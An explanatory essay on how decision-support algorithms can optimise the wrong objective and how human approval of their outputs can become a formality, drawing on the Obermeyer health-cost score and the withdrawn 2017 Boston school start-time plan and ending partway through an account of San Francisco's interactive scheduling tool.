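# When decision-support algorithms optimise the wrong goal, and when people approve their outputs without using them

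## Objectives, preferences and empty approval

A decision-support system is software that recommends, scores or ranks, while a person or body formally decides. Hospitals use such systems to choose patients for extra care, job centres to sort the unemployed, courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and retailers to set prices. The practice is older than machine learning. Operational research, which applies mathematics to planning and logistics, has given professional decision-makers such tools since the first half of the twentieth century, as Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024) recount in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*.

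Decision support can fail even when the software runs as its makers intended. The system may optimise for a goal that differs from what the deciders or the people affected want. The human decision may also be empty, as when someone signs without looking or an organisation installs the system and carries on as before. Empty approval makes a wrong goal harder to notice, because the person who signs was supposed to catch it.

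### From a goal to a recommendation

Before a system can recommend anything, someone has to define a good result as a quantity that a computer can calculate. This quantity is the objective function, which the system makes as large or as small as possible. A firm that plans delivery routes might choose to minimise total distance. It will also set constraints, which every plan must meet regardless of their effect on the objective, such as delivering to each customer that day and keeping drivers within their legal hours. If the firm cares about fuel and punctuality as well as distance, it needs weights, the numbers that set how much each goal counts relative to the others. The software then searches for the best-scoring plan that satisfies the constraints. A person looks at the plan and accepts, changes or rejects it. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override.

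This choice is a little harder to see in predictive systems, because training them to reduce prediction error sounds neutral. Their makers train them on past records to estimate some quantity for each person, such as the chance of finding work within three months, and the estimates determine the ranking. Somebody still has to choose that quantity, which data scientists call the label.

Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, write the choice of a system as a formula:

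F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + w₂ρ₂(A) + …

Here A is a candidate system and g(A) measures how well it does its main job. Each ρ is a statistic about society, such as the unemployment rate among women, and each w is the weight on that statistic. Whoever commissions the system picks the A with the highest F.

An invented example shows that changing the weights alone can change which system scores higher. System A would put 600 of 1,000 job seekers into work, with a difference of 10 percentage points between men's and women's success rates. System B would place 580, with a difference of 4 percentage points. If the commissioner awards one point per placement and deducts 2 points for every percentage point of difference, A wins by 580 to 572. If the deduction is 5 points, B wins by 560 to 550.

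### Whose objective?

A system's stakeholders are the commissioner, who pays for it and sets its purpose; the operator, who runs it from day to day; the decider, who uses it to make decisions and signs them; and the people affected by the result. One person may hold several of these roles, though in large organisations different people usually hold them. The analyst who builds the model also has her own habits. Bellenguez and colleagues remark that analysts who specialise in combinatorial optimisation, the search for the best arrangement among a finite number, tend to find combinatorial problems wherever they look.

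An objective gap is the difference between what the system optimises and what a *named* group of stakeholders wants. A route planner that minimises distance may have no gap relative to the firm's owner but a wide one relative to the driver. Calling a system "misaligned" is therefore incomplete without saying which group's wants it fails to match.

The same caution applies to overrides, although people often expect the human decider to catch the machine's mistakes. Tschiatschek and colleagues separate the strategic decision-maker, who chooses the algorithm, from the practical decision-maker, who decides individual cases. They observe that if the practical decision-maker can overrule the algorithm freely, the strategic one has no control over which values the process realises. They also prove that even when practical decision-makers may change only a small fraction of the recommendations, in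 some situations a strategic decision-maker who ignores their behaviour will choose the wrong algorithm by the strategic decision-maker's own standards.

A job-centre clerk can depart from the ministry's goals in good faith. A clerk who knows each client's prospects perfectly might give training to whoever gains most from it, unaware that the ministry also wanted to encourage particular groups to improve their qualifications. Overriding the algorithm then brings the decision into line with the clerk's goal but moves it away from the ministry's. Whose goal should take priority is a political question that the software cannot settle.

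### Four sources of an objective gap

Perhaps most often, the algorithm optimises a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal they care about, such as arrests for crime, exam marks for learning, or spending for illness. Proxies are unavoidable because computers need numbers and many goals can't be measured directly. They cause problems when they diverge from the goal, especially when they diverge more for some people than for others.

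A goal can also be missing altogether, and the omission can do more harm when the optimiser is stronger. In the routing example that Bellenguez and colleagues use throughout their paper, analysts look for the shortest or quickest tour and rarely ask where the driver would like to stop for lunch. A planner working by hand also leaves this out, but does less harm. She cannot find the true optimum, so some slack remains and drivers adapt to it. An efficient algorithm removes that slack, including the time drivers used to rest or talk with a colleague. Bellenguez and colleagues also cite a case from Russell Ackoff, a pioneer of operational research, in which workers rejected an optimised scheme of monetary rewards. The analysts had considered only money, although free time was also a possible reward.

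Even a complete list of goals must be weighted, and people do not have ready-made weights in mind. Analysts can use preference elicitation, which means asking stakeholders structured questions to infer what they value and by how much. For example, an analyst might ask whether someone would accept ten more minutes of travel to avoid starting before seven, and then ask about twenty. The point at which the answer changes gives an exchange rate between the two goals. Such rates depend on how the question is worded and who is asked, so an elicited weight is still an estimate, though generally a better one than the analyst's guess.

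Finally, stakeholders may disagree, so that no single objective suits them all. Suppose that managers rank three plans A, B, C, that staff rank them B, C, A, and that clients rank them C, A, B. Two groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever plan is chosen, a majority prefers another. Arrow's theorem, which Bellenguez and colleagues cite, shows that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can do all of the following: accept any set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options without regard to a third, and avoid making one person a dictator.

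A weighted sum uses how strongly people feel as well as the order of their preferences, so someone has to choose the weights that determine how much one person's strong feeling counts against another's.

The repair depends on why the objective is wrong. A bad proxy needs to be replaced with other data, and a missing goal needs to be discussed with the people who hold it. If the weights are wrong, eliciting people's preferences can improve them. If people disagree about the objective, better modelling will not settle the matter, and someone with the authority to decide has to do so.

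### A health-care score that predicted cost

Many American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems buy software to find the patients who would gain most. Such tools score roughly 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used products. Outside researchers seldom see a commercial system's objective, but this team had it, along with the inputs, the scores and the patients' later health.

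The product relied on two successive substitutions. It is hard to determine whether the programme would cause a patient to benefit, so health systems assume that the neediest patients benefit most. Need has no single measure, so the manufacturer trained the software to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, with race excluded from the data.

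Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients who had the same score, using 2013 to 2015 data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically marked patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The team then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the cut-off were equally ill in both groups. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

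The score worked well as a forecast of spending. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The disparity arose because Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers point to obstacles such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. A more accurate forecast of cost would therefore have kept the disparity. The score would have passed an audit that tested it against its own objective, which is why such audits cannot find an objective gap.

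To see how much the choice of label mattered, the team trained three new predictors in the same way, each to predict a different quantity, and looked at the patients each one ranked at or above the 97th percentile.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
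| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group accounted for about a quarter less total spending, but almost as much avoidable spending. The manufacturer had a reasonable defence for predicting cost, since the programmes exist partly to save money. But they save it mainly by preventing emergencies, so total cost was a doubtful label even for an insurer that cared only about saving money.

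The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed them. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer then began an unpaid collaboration to build better health measures into a later version of the product. The 84% reduction was calculated from the manufacturer's records and does not measure who received care afterwards.

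Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that changing the label is enough and that developers need no new statistical technique. In a comment in *Nature* the following year, Kusner and Loftus (2020) used the case to argue that developers should also model how the data came about, including how access to care shapes cost, and build predictive systems together with the people those systems are likely to affect. Relabelling is supported by a measured result. The call for causal models still has some force, because a count of *diagnosed* conditions is also a proxy, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor receives few diagnoses.

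### Two forms of symbolic adoption

Under the hospital's procedure, many enrolments depended on a doctor's decision as well as the score. Human review of this kind is the usual safeguard against a flawed objective, but it protects people only if a reviewer actually evaluates the algorithm's output.

Symbolic adoption is formal acceptance of a system or its output that does not involve substantive use of it. In unexamined approval, or rubber-stamping, the output takes effect because a person signs it without assessing it. In adoption without use, an organisation accepts or displays a system while its decisions go on as before. For the people affected these are nearly opposites. Under unexamined approval the software in effect decides, errors included. Under adoption without use it decides nothing, and its errors are harmless along with its merits. (An approval that people meant and later withdrew,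 as with Boston's school timetable of 2017, is a different thing again.)

Organisation theorists described both habits long before they became a concern about algorithms. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations take on departments, programmes and procedures that often have little to do with their daily work because doing so gives them legitimacy. Society comes to regard certain structures as proper and rational, and organisations that adopt them gain trust, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structures help their work. Meyer and Rowan count data processing among the techniques that confer legitimacy, and write that using such techniques "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence".

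General rules fit particular cases badly, however, and close inspection would expose the misfit. So organisations "decouple", in Meyer and Rowan's term: they keep the formal structure but let the work diverge from it, reduce inspection to ceremony and rely on everyone's good faith. Meyer and Rowan expect this most where output is hard to appraise, as in schools and government offices, and least where customers can inspect the product. Many public decision-support systems operate in settings where the theory predicts adoption without real use. The article offers propositions and illustrations but no measurements. It does not treat decoupling as mere hypocrisy, since the arrangement lets staff respond to the case in front of them, and a caseworker who quietly ignores a bad score may be helping her clients.

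In *Information in organizations as signal and symbol*, Feldman and March (1981) pointed to empirical studies in which organisations gather more information than they use and go on asking for more. Theories of rational choice, by contrast, imply that organisations seek information when its value for the decision justifies the cost. Feldman and March suggested that social norms give information a symbolic value, because a competent decision-maker is expected to ask for the facts and asking for them therefore demonstrates competence. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012), a practitioner's summary, quotes a line from the article: "They ask for reports and do not read them."

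The summary also gives more ordinary explanations that deserve some weight. People can absorb only so much information, and the staff who collect it are often not the staff who use it. Decision-makers expect criticism afterwards, so they gather information to prepare for every outcome. Where colleagues slant figures to win arguments, decision-makers learn to discount figures. An unread risk score may therefore be a symbol of careful decision-making, or people may simply have had more information than they could absorb.

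A human's involvement can also be symbolic. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, describes a field experiment by Yang and colleagues on financial advice. Clients took up AI-generated advice more readily when a human adviser was involved, especially for risky investments. The experimenters could not explain this by clients thinking the advice was better. They attribute it to the emotional appeal of a person, and report that clients gained from the extra uptake. A human adviser would presumably increase the uptake of bad advice just as much.

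### What a high agreement rate leaves open

An auditor who finds that people followed a system in 99.4% of cases cannot tell from that figure alone whether they were rubber-stamping its outputs, though the auditor may well suspect it. The suspicion can matter in law, because some rules depend on whether a person took a meaningful part in the decision.

In a hypothetical example, an office handles 1,000 cases and overrides the system in 6 of them. A careful review later finds that 50 of the recommendations were wrong. Even if every override corrected a wrong recommendation, the office caught only 12% of the errors and let 44 through. If the review had instead found only 6 wrong recommendations, the same 6 overrides would be unremarkable and might have caught every error. With N cases, K overrides and W wrong recommendations, the agreement rate is 1 − K/N, which does not depend on W, while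 the share of errors caught is at most K/W (or 100% if K is larger than W).

Likewise, a low agreement rate does not prove that deciders are catching the algorithm's errors. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong and deciders overrode 100 at random, they would correct about 5 errors and spoil about 95 good recommendations. Real deciders don't override at random, but they can also depart from the algorithm without good reason. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues on demand forecasting. Participants tended to average their own estimate and the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they had information that the algorithm lacked. They therefore relied on the algorithm too much when their private knowledge was valuable and too little when it was not. Telling them which inputs the algorithm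 used reduced this bias.

Overriding an algorithm can improve results. In the same collection, Wang and colleagues report a field experiment on loan applications in which people and algorithm together did better than either alone. The gain grew when evaluators used inconsistencies in the algorithm's output as a cue to overrule it. Kesavan and colleagues found that letting staff at an American chain of car-parts shops adjust the forecasts that fed the stock-ordering algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. The benefit in both cases depended on where people intervened, so a manager who responds to a suspiciously high agreement rate by demanding more overrides would get neither result.

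All of this assumes that somebody can identify the wrong recommendations, and doing so requires a standard from outside the system. The health-care score had little wrong with it when judged by how well it forecast spending.

### Better measures of unexamined approval

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, because software usually logs when a decider opens a file and when she signs. If a file takes five minutes to read and the typical approval takes twenty seconds, deciders are not reading the file. Longer times prove less, since a file can stay open while nobody reads it. Comparing the time deciders spend on hard and easy cases is more informative. If they spend about the same time on both, they probably aren't noticing which cases are hard.

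An auditor can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. She slips recommendations she knows to be wrong into the ordinary flow, counts how many the deciders stop, and intercepts the rest before they affect anyone. If deciders stop 6 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 24%, so small trials give imprecise estimates. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because harmful errors tend to look plausible, and an absurd recommendation only tests whether the decider is paying attention at all.

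Many systems ask for a written reason only when the person deciding disagrees, which makes agreeing easier. Asking for a reason in both cases removes this imbalance and leaves a record to examine. A useful reason for agreeing mentions a fact about the case that the output did not contain. The same sentence pasted under four hundred approvals is fairly strong evidence that nobody assessed those cases. This measure becomes less effective over time, because people learn what an acceptable reason sounds like.

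The most informative test is whether decisions change when the output changes. An organisation can withhold the recommendation in a random sample of cases, have deciders record their own view before they see it, or vary it in trial files. If decisions follow the output even when it contains planted errors, deciders are approving it without examining it. If decisions stay the same whatever the output, the organisation has adopted the system without using it. In substantive use, deciders follow sound recommendations and reject unsound ones. Agreement rates and time spent per file cannot distinguish these patterns. Only this test detects adoption without use, in which deciders may spend an hour on every file without looking at the score.

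Where experiments are impossible, an auditor can compare real decisions with those expected if the decision-makers had added nothing to the algorithm's score. Obermeyer and colleagues made this comparison for doctors who received background information on every patient scoring above the 55th percentile and a prompt to consider enrolling them. Of the patients who ended up in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each score band, at the real enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have given 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on eligibility rules and on which clinic a patient attended, so the doctors may have read every file carefully and still barely changed the result.

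## Boston, 2017: a school timetable approved and then dropped

On 6 December 2017 the Boston School Committee, which governs the city's public schools, voted unanimously for a new policy on school start times. The policy listed goals that every future timetable had to optimise. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) computed a timetable from those goals, and the district published it. Sixteen days after the vote, the superintendent withdrew the timetable. The software had worked as intended. Unlike the hospital score, which used spending as a stand-in for illness, it also optimised goals that officials had openly chosen. But the list was probably missing a goal, because none of those goals measured how much a family's daily schedule would have to change.

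### Why start times and bus costs are one problem

A Boston school bus carries students for one school at a time, but it can serve up to three schools in a morning if they start at different times. If all the schools started at 8:30, each would need its own buses, so start times affect how many buses the district has to run. Distance matters too, because a bus that drops off its students at 7:30 can serve a school that starts at 8:30 only if it can reach that school's first stop and finish the route in time.

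In *From School Buses to Start Times*, the MIT team's own account of the project, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) report that transport took up more than 10% of the Boston school district's $1 billion budget. No American district spent more on transport per student. Since 1990, Boston's schools had started in three tiers, at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. District policy required schools to rotate through the tiers every five years, but nobody enforced it, and most schools kept the times they got in 1990.

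By 2017 about 74% of high-school students started school before 8:00. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later for teenagers, because changes in the body clock during puberty keep them from falling asleep early. Elementary schools started later in neighbourhoods with higher incomes (a correlation of 0.78), and economically disadvantaged high-school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30. The district had considered reform for years, but its staff drew the bus routes by hand and could not work out what a new timetable would cost.

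### How the model chose start times

The district held a competition for a better way to plan its buses, and the MIT team won. Its routing algorithm, BiRD, assigns students to stops and links the stops into trips. For each school it produces several alternative sets of trips, some with few buses and long rides, others with more buses and shorter rides. It then picks one set per school to minimise the number of buses the district needs. Using more buses for one school can reduce the district's total, because a shorter trip frees the bus sooner for another school. On artificial districts, choosing between two sets per school cut the number of buses by 20% compared with having only one.

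Nobody could run BiRD on every possible timetable, since the number of timetables grows exponentially with the number of schools. The team therefore built a proxy for transport cost. Take two trips that one bus could make in succession, with a gap of Δt minutes between the end of the first and the beginning of the second. The pair has a cost of

c = −(1 − Δt/T) if Δt is less than T, and 0 otherwise

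where T is the longest gap at which reusing the bus is worthwhile. The model minimises cost, so a negative number is a reward. A pair with no gap costs −1, a pair with a gap of half T costs −0.5, and a pair that one bus cannot serve costs 0. Adding these figures over all the trips of two schools gives a joint cost for starting one school at a certain time and the other at another. Joint costs alone left too few schools with early and late starts, so the team added a second term that rewards spreading schools across the morning. In a test on an artificial district with three permitted start times, the model's timetable needed 136 buses. Spreading the routes evenly over the three times needed 151.

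The model represents most other goals as penalties that depend on a single school's start time. A high school might have a large penalty at 7:30 and none at 8:30. The full objective is a weighted sum of the penalties for all the goals, including transport, and policymakers set the weights.

The software lowers the total by local search. It starts with some timetable, picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until it finds no improvement. The search can get stuck at a timetable that no small change improves, so the team ran it several times from random starting points. With enough restarts, even changing one school at a time came close to the best known result on artificial data.

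The district took four goals from a consultation that began in 2016, and was to pursue them all equitably. It wanted as many high-school students as possible to start after 8:00, as few elementary students as possible to finish after 4:00, priority for schools with many special-education students, and savings on transport to go to classrooms. The proposed timetable would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and of elementary students finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. Bertsimas and colleagues put the money available for classrooms at up to $18 million. A later paper on the project, *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, gives a figure of $12 million a year. These reductions and savings are forecasts, since the timetable never took effect.

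### What families wanted, and what it would have cost

In a district survey, 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff rated start times from 7:00 to 9:30, at 15-minute intervals, on a scale of 1 to 7. To give any timetable a preference score, the researchers rescaled the answers so that each person's favourite time scored 1 and least favourite 0. They averaged the answers within each school, counting parents twice as heavily as staff, and then averaged the school scores, weighted by enrolment.

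The team plotted the preference score against the number of buses and found that each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. The most popular start times were between 8:00 and 8:30, and schools that start at the same time cannot share buses. Families also disagreed about start times. At one large elementary school, every time on offer had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it, according to Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the School Committee on 15 November. A parent quoted on the same slide concluded, "let's take the parental preference piece largely off the table".

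The district largely stopped optimising average preference across the city and moved to the broader goals, although the team did use a preference score for schools with many special-education students. The reasoning is fair but incomplete, because parents who disagree about the best start time may all agree that a sudden two-hour move is bad. The survey measured how people felt about each time, but not how much a change from their current time would disrupt their lives. A mother who slightly prefers 8:00 to 9:30, for example, may have arranged her job and childcare around 9:30.

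Response rates were also lower at schools with more disadvantaged students. To steady the averages where few people replied, the researchers added three imaginary parents with citywide average preferences to every school. If only three real parents replied, the citywide average made up half of that school's parental average. Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that the survey could not show whether households with different incomes, and so perhaps different working hours, wanted different times for their younger children.

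### December 2017

The City of Boston's *School Committee meeting* agenda for 6 December listed school start times for action, and the committee approved the policy that evening. The next morning, *Many Boston high-school students will get to sleep in a bit later* (adamg, 2017), a post on the local news site Universal Hub, relayed a radio report that members of the MIT team were supposed to work overnight so that the district could release the schedules that day. Metro US's *Here are the new Boston Public School start times* reported that the district then published new times for 105 of its 125 schools.

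The timetable would have changed start times at 84% of the schools. The median change was one hour, but district officials said some schools would have to shift by two hours or more. Some parents learned that their child's school would move from 9:30 to 7:15 a.m. Families with children at several schools faced up to three bus schedules.

A week after the vote, the superintendent, Tommy Chang, defended the plan at a meeting that WBUR (2017), the public radio station, described as contentious. He said the aim had been to make the most equitable decisions for the entire system. Parents carried signs that read "Families over algorithms", and more than 8,000 people signed an online petition. A city councillor, Tito Jackson, proposed a resolution of disapproval. The council did not vote on it because its rules required unanimous consent to act on a matter on the day it was introduced (Fort Point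 Boston, 2017). Another councillor, Michelle Wu, threatened on 15 December to vote against the school budget. She also argued that no school should have to change its start time by more than an hour from one year to the next, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017).

Chang gave way on 22 December and withdrew the timetable for 2018–19. In his letter to families, which appears in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he blamed "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". He did not disown the policy behind the timetable, and he promised a new schedule for later years.

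### What officials had seen when they voted

The committee seems to have approved an objective before anyone had seen the timetable it implied. The policy set criteria for future timetables to optimise, and the school-by-school times came out after the vote. Parents, at least, could not have checked their own school's times beforehand.

Officials had a fair idea of the citywide totals, and some may well have seen draft timetables. The MIT team had explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for the district, and its paper compares several complete scenarios by their citywide results. Campus Safety's *Boston Public Schools to Change Start Times in 2018* quoted Chang on "initial scenarios" in which up to 80% of high schools would start after 8:00. Two School Committee members, Michael Loconto and Regina Robinson, sat on the district's working group.

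The totals showed the plan's benefits, a drop in early high-school starts from 74% to 6% and a saving of millions, but they were a poor guide to what followed. They did not show that some schools would still need buses at 7:15, or which elementary schools would take those early slots. The committee had approved a rule for producing timetables, and members could judge it properly only after somebody had run it and published the result for each school.

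### A worked example of a missing goal

An invented district has a high school and two elementary schools, Elm and Oak. Each can start at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. A timetable gets 12 penalty points if the high school starts at 7:30, 6 for each elementary school that starts at 9:30 and so finishes late, and 10 for each pair of schools that start at the same time, because they cannot share buses. The best timetable has the fewest points.

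The district can then add a penalty for each hour a school moves from its current time. The table shows the current timetable and the three best alternatives, first without the penalty and then with two sizes of penalty.

| Timetable | High school | Elm | Oak | Hours moved | No penalty | 4 points an hour | 7 points an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 7:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 | 0 | 18 | 18 | **18** |
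| Plan A | 9:30 | 7:30 | 8:30 | 4 | **0** | 16 | 28 |
| Plan B | 9:30 | 8:30 | 7:30 | 4 | **0** | 16 | 28 |
| Plan C | 8:30 | 7:30 | 9:30 | 2 | 6 | **14** | 20 |

Without a penalty, Plans A and B meet every goal and tie for first place, although B moves Oak by two hours and A by only one. With a penalty of 4 points an hour, Plan C wins. It leaves Oak with its late finish but halves the disruption. At 7 points an hour, the district does best to change nothing. The best choice changes at 3 and 6 points, so a fairly small change in one weight can decide whether the district changes its timetable at all.

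The penalty need not be proportional to the hours moved. If the district squares the hours in each move, one two-hour move counts as much as four one-hour moves. Plan A then has 6 units of disruption and Plan B has 8, which breaks the tie in favour of Plan A, the plan that spares Oak the two-hour move.

The example also shows how local search gets stuck. With no penalty, a search that changes one school at a time could begin with the current timetable, move the high school to 8:30 (total 16) and then reach Plan C by moving Elm to 7:30 (total 6). Moving any single school now makes the total worse, so the search stops without finding Plan A or Plan B. To avoid this problem, the team restarted its search from different timetables.

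### The dispute over the cause

On the day Chang withdrew the timetable, the *Boston Globe* ran an opinion article, "Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked", by Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab. They criticised the changes but blamed the political process that had determined how the algorithm would treat competing interests. They were right about responsibility, since the software could not have chosen its own weights. Their article is less convincing as a charge that officials chose badly, because the goals had support in sleep research and in what people had said at public meetings, and nobody at the protests seems to have argued that teenagers should start earlier.

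Ito changed his mind after he and Crockford met the researchers. *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* (Ito, 2018) recalls that the team showed them a photograph of the protesting parents, nearly all of them white, in a school system where about 15% of students are white. Ito came to believe that families who stood to lose good start times had defeated a plan that was better for most people. He suggests that the families who would have gained probably paid less attention. Bertsimas and colleagues express a similar view more sharply, and hope that algorithms will free leaders from "the political whims of special interest groups".

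A photograph of one crowd is weak evidence about who opposed the plan. The Boston branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice also opposed it. Their joint statement with another group, reproduced by the parent organisation QUEST, called the decision "not racially equitable". They and the district disagreed partly about what equity meant. The district looked at how it distributed desirable start times, while the civil-rights groups looked at who could afford to adjust. A salaried parent may be able to move a meeting, but a parent on fixed shifts may have to pay for childcare or give up the job. QUEST's *Parents protest new school start times* (2017) quoted an estimate that the extra cost would take a third of the monthly income of a family of four in poverty.

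Even the figures on start times are in dispute. Law professor Ellen Goodman, in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, reports that, in the district's analysis, about 54% of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old timetable, that slot was the most common one only for White students, 39% of whom had it. QUEST read the district's analysis as showing that Black, Latino, White and Asian families would all lose starts between 8:00 and 9:00. The two readings conflict unless they count different things, such as students in one case and schools in the other.

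Goodman mostly blames the consultation. It reached about 10,000 people and included 17 community meetings, but it did not show families how the shifts would change their schedules or let people try the model. She would have had residents work with draft versions and respond to each, and given unhappy families a way to seek an explanation or an exception. Ito likewise believes people would generally have accepted the timetable if they had understood its purposes. The *Globe* later published a simulation in which readers could vary cost, parental preference and student health, which he thinks would have been extremely useful from the start. In San Francisco in 2021, officials explored many timetables before choosing one.

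Goodman concedes that too many families may have found the change unacceptable however officials explained it. Understanding why a school must open at 7:15 does not make it easier for a family to get there on time. Early drafts would have helped mainly by revealing the objection while officials could still change the weights.

The researchers answer that the families' legitimate concerns can become further objectives in the model, and their technical appendix supports this. The first goal it lists among those the team explored with the district is a cost for moving a school from its current time, and the district could choose how that cost depended on the size of the move. Wu's one-hour limit would have been even easier to include, as a constraint on each school's possible start times. Joint costs already link the start times of two schools, so they could presumably also discourage awkward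 combinations for schools that share many siblings. The model could have accounted for stability, but officials either left it out or gave it too little weight to matter.

This diagnosis seems the best supported. Chang blamed the disruption in his letter, and the later paper on the project also attributes the opposition to how large the changes were. The diagnosis is compatible with Goodman's, because officials would have learned through better consultation that the goal was missing. Nobody tested whether a gentler plan would have survived. Someone would also have had to choose the size of the penalty, and the survey had not collected the information needed to set it.

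A penalty on change protects whatever times schools already have, and in Boston those times were worse for poorer students. As Goodman puts it, more stability would have meant less equity. A penalty large enough to satisfy every protester could have left the 1990 timetable in place, much as a penalty of 7 points an hour keeps the current times in the example.

Goals added for whole schools can also overlook individual students. The plan was meant to favour medically fragile children, yet the Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times* described a girl with chronic lung disease who takes her breakfast slowly overnight through a feeding tube and travels to school with a nurse. An average over her school's special-education students would barely reflect her morning routine. For cases like hers, Goodman's proposal to let people seek exceptions would probably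 help more than adding another term to the objective.

### The bus routes that stayed

The district kept using BiRD, the other half of the MIT team's work, after the protests. It had first used the algorithm for the 2017–18 school year, with the old start times. According to the education news site The 74, BiRD did in 30 minutes what had taken a team of ten people 3,000 hours. In the first year the district removed 50 buses and saved almost $5 million, while the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

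Most people could agree on running fewer buses if children did not have to walk or ride much further, and the routing algorithm capped both walking distance and time on the bus. Routes already changed every year as students moved between schools, so new routes disrupted families' routines less than changing a start time that had stood since 1990.

The district was also more cautious with the buses. BiRD's routes could serve every student with 530 buses, compared with 650 under the routes drawn by hand, and would have saved an estimated $10 million to $15 million. Officials removed only 50 of the possible 120 buses that year because they wanted a smooth transition. A few months later, they proposed new start times for 105 schools at once.

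## San Francisco, 2021: letting officials explore many timetables

In December 2020, three years after Boston withdrew its timetable, the chief of operations for the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) asked Arthur Delarue for help changing the start times, which the district had to do. Delarue had worked on the Boston plan as a doctoral student. He took the job on with Zhen Lian and with Sébastien Martin, who had also been on the Boston team. They built a tool that let officials look through several thousand timetables, rather than recommending a single one as the Boston team had. The schedule that officials chose took effect in August 2021.

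Delarue, Lian and Martin (2026) call this interactive optimisation in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. The people who know the goals steer the search by looking at solutions and adding or dropping requirements as they learn what trade-offs each one involves. In an earlier abstract of the same work, Lian describes the difficulty as a chicken-and-egg dilemma. Policymakers understand the goals but cannot solve the scheduling problem, while researchers can solve it but don't know the policy well enough to say what to solve for.

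### Thousands of good timetables instead of one

With 133 schools and three permitted start times, there are 3¹³³ possible timetables, a number with 64 digits. Finding good ones depends on estimating bus costs quickly. The researchers replaced the Boston cost model with a much simpler approximation and could then produce an optimised timetable in tens of seconds instead of 30 minutes, according to UVA Darden, the University of Virginia business school where Delarue teaches. Producing 3,000 timetables would take one computer about two months at 30 minutes each, but only 25 hours at 30 seconds each.

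The trade-off was that a rough model's cost estimates are less accurate, so the timetable with the lowest estimate may not be the cheapest to run. Delarue told Darden that the team wanted solutions that were "good enough" and would not wreck the bus budget, even if they were not the best.

Officials need not lose much by giving up the single optimum, because many timetables are nearly as good as one another. In the invented Boston example, Plans A and B tied on every stated goal, but only one avoided a two-hour move for Oak. Software that outputs a single timetable hides such ties. If officials can see a few thousand timetables with similar bus costs, they can choose among them using criteria that aren't in the objective function.

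The idea has a long history in operational research. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* cites work going back to a 1972 article by Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg, who applied an interactive method to running an academic department. It also cites a 1982 article by Brill, Chang and Hopkins on generating alternative land-use plans.

### One round with the spreadsheet

Officials ticked boxes in a Google spreadsheet to impose constraints, and the tool returned the best timetables that met them. The figures below are invented and cover five timetables instead of thousands.

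| Timetable | Extra bus cost a year | Schools moved by an hour or more | Nearby elementary schools finish together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | 34 | No |
| B | $100,000 | 28 | Yes |
| C | $300,000 | 16 | Yes |
| D | $400,000 | 9 | No |
| E | $900,000 | 8 | Yes |

An official wants nearby elementary schools to finish at the same time so that their teachers can train together. She ticks the box for this, which removes timetables A and D, and sees that the requirement costs $100,000 a year. Next she allows at most 20 schools to move by an hour or more. This removes B and leaves C as the cheapest, which adds another $200,000. When she tightens the limit to 10 schools, only E is left, and the cost rises by another $600,000.

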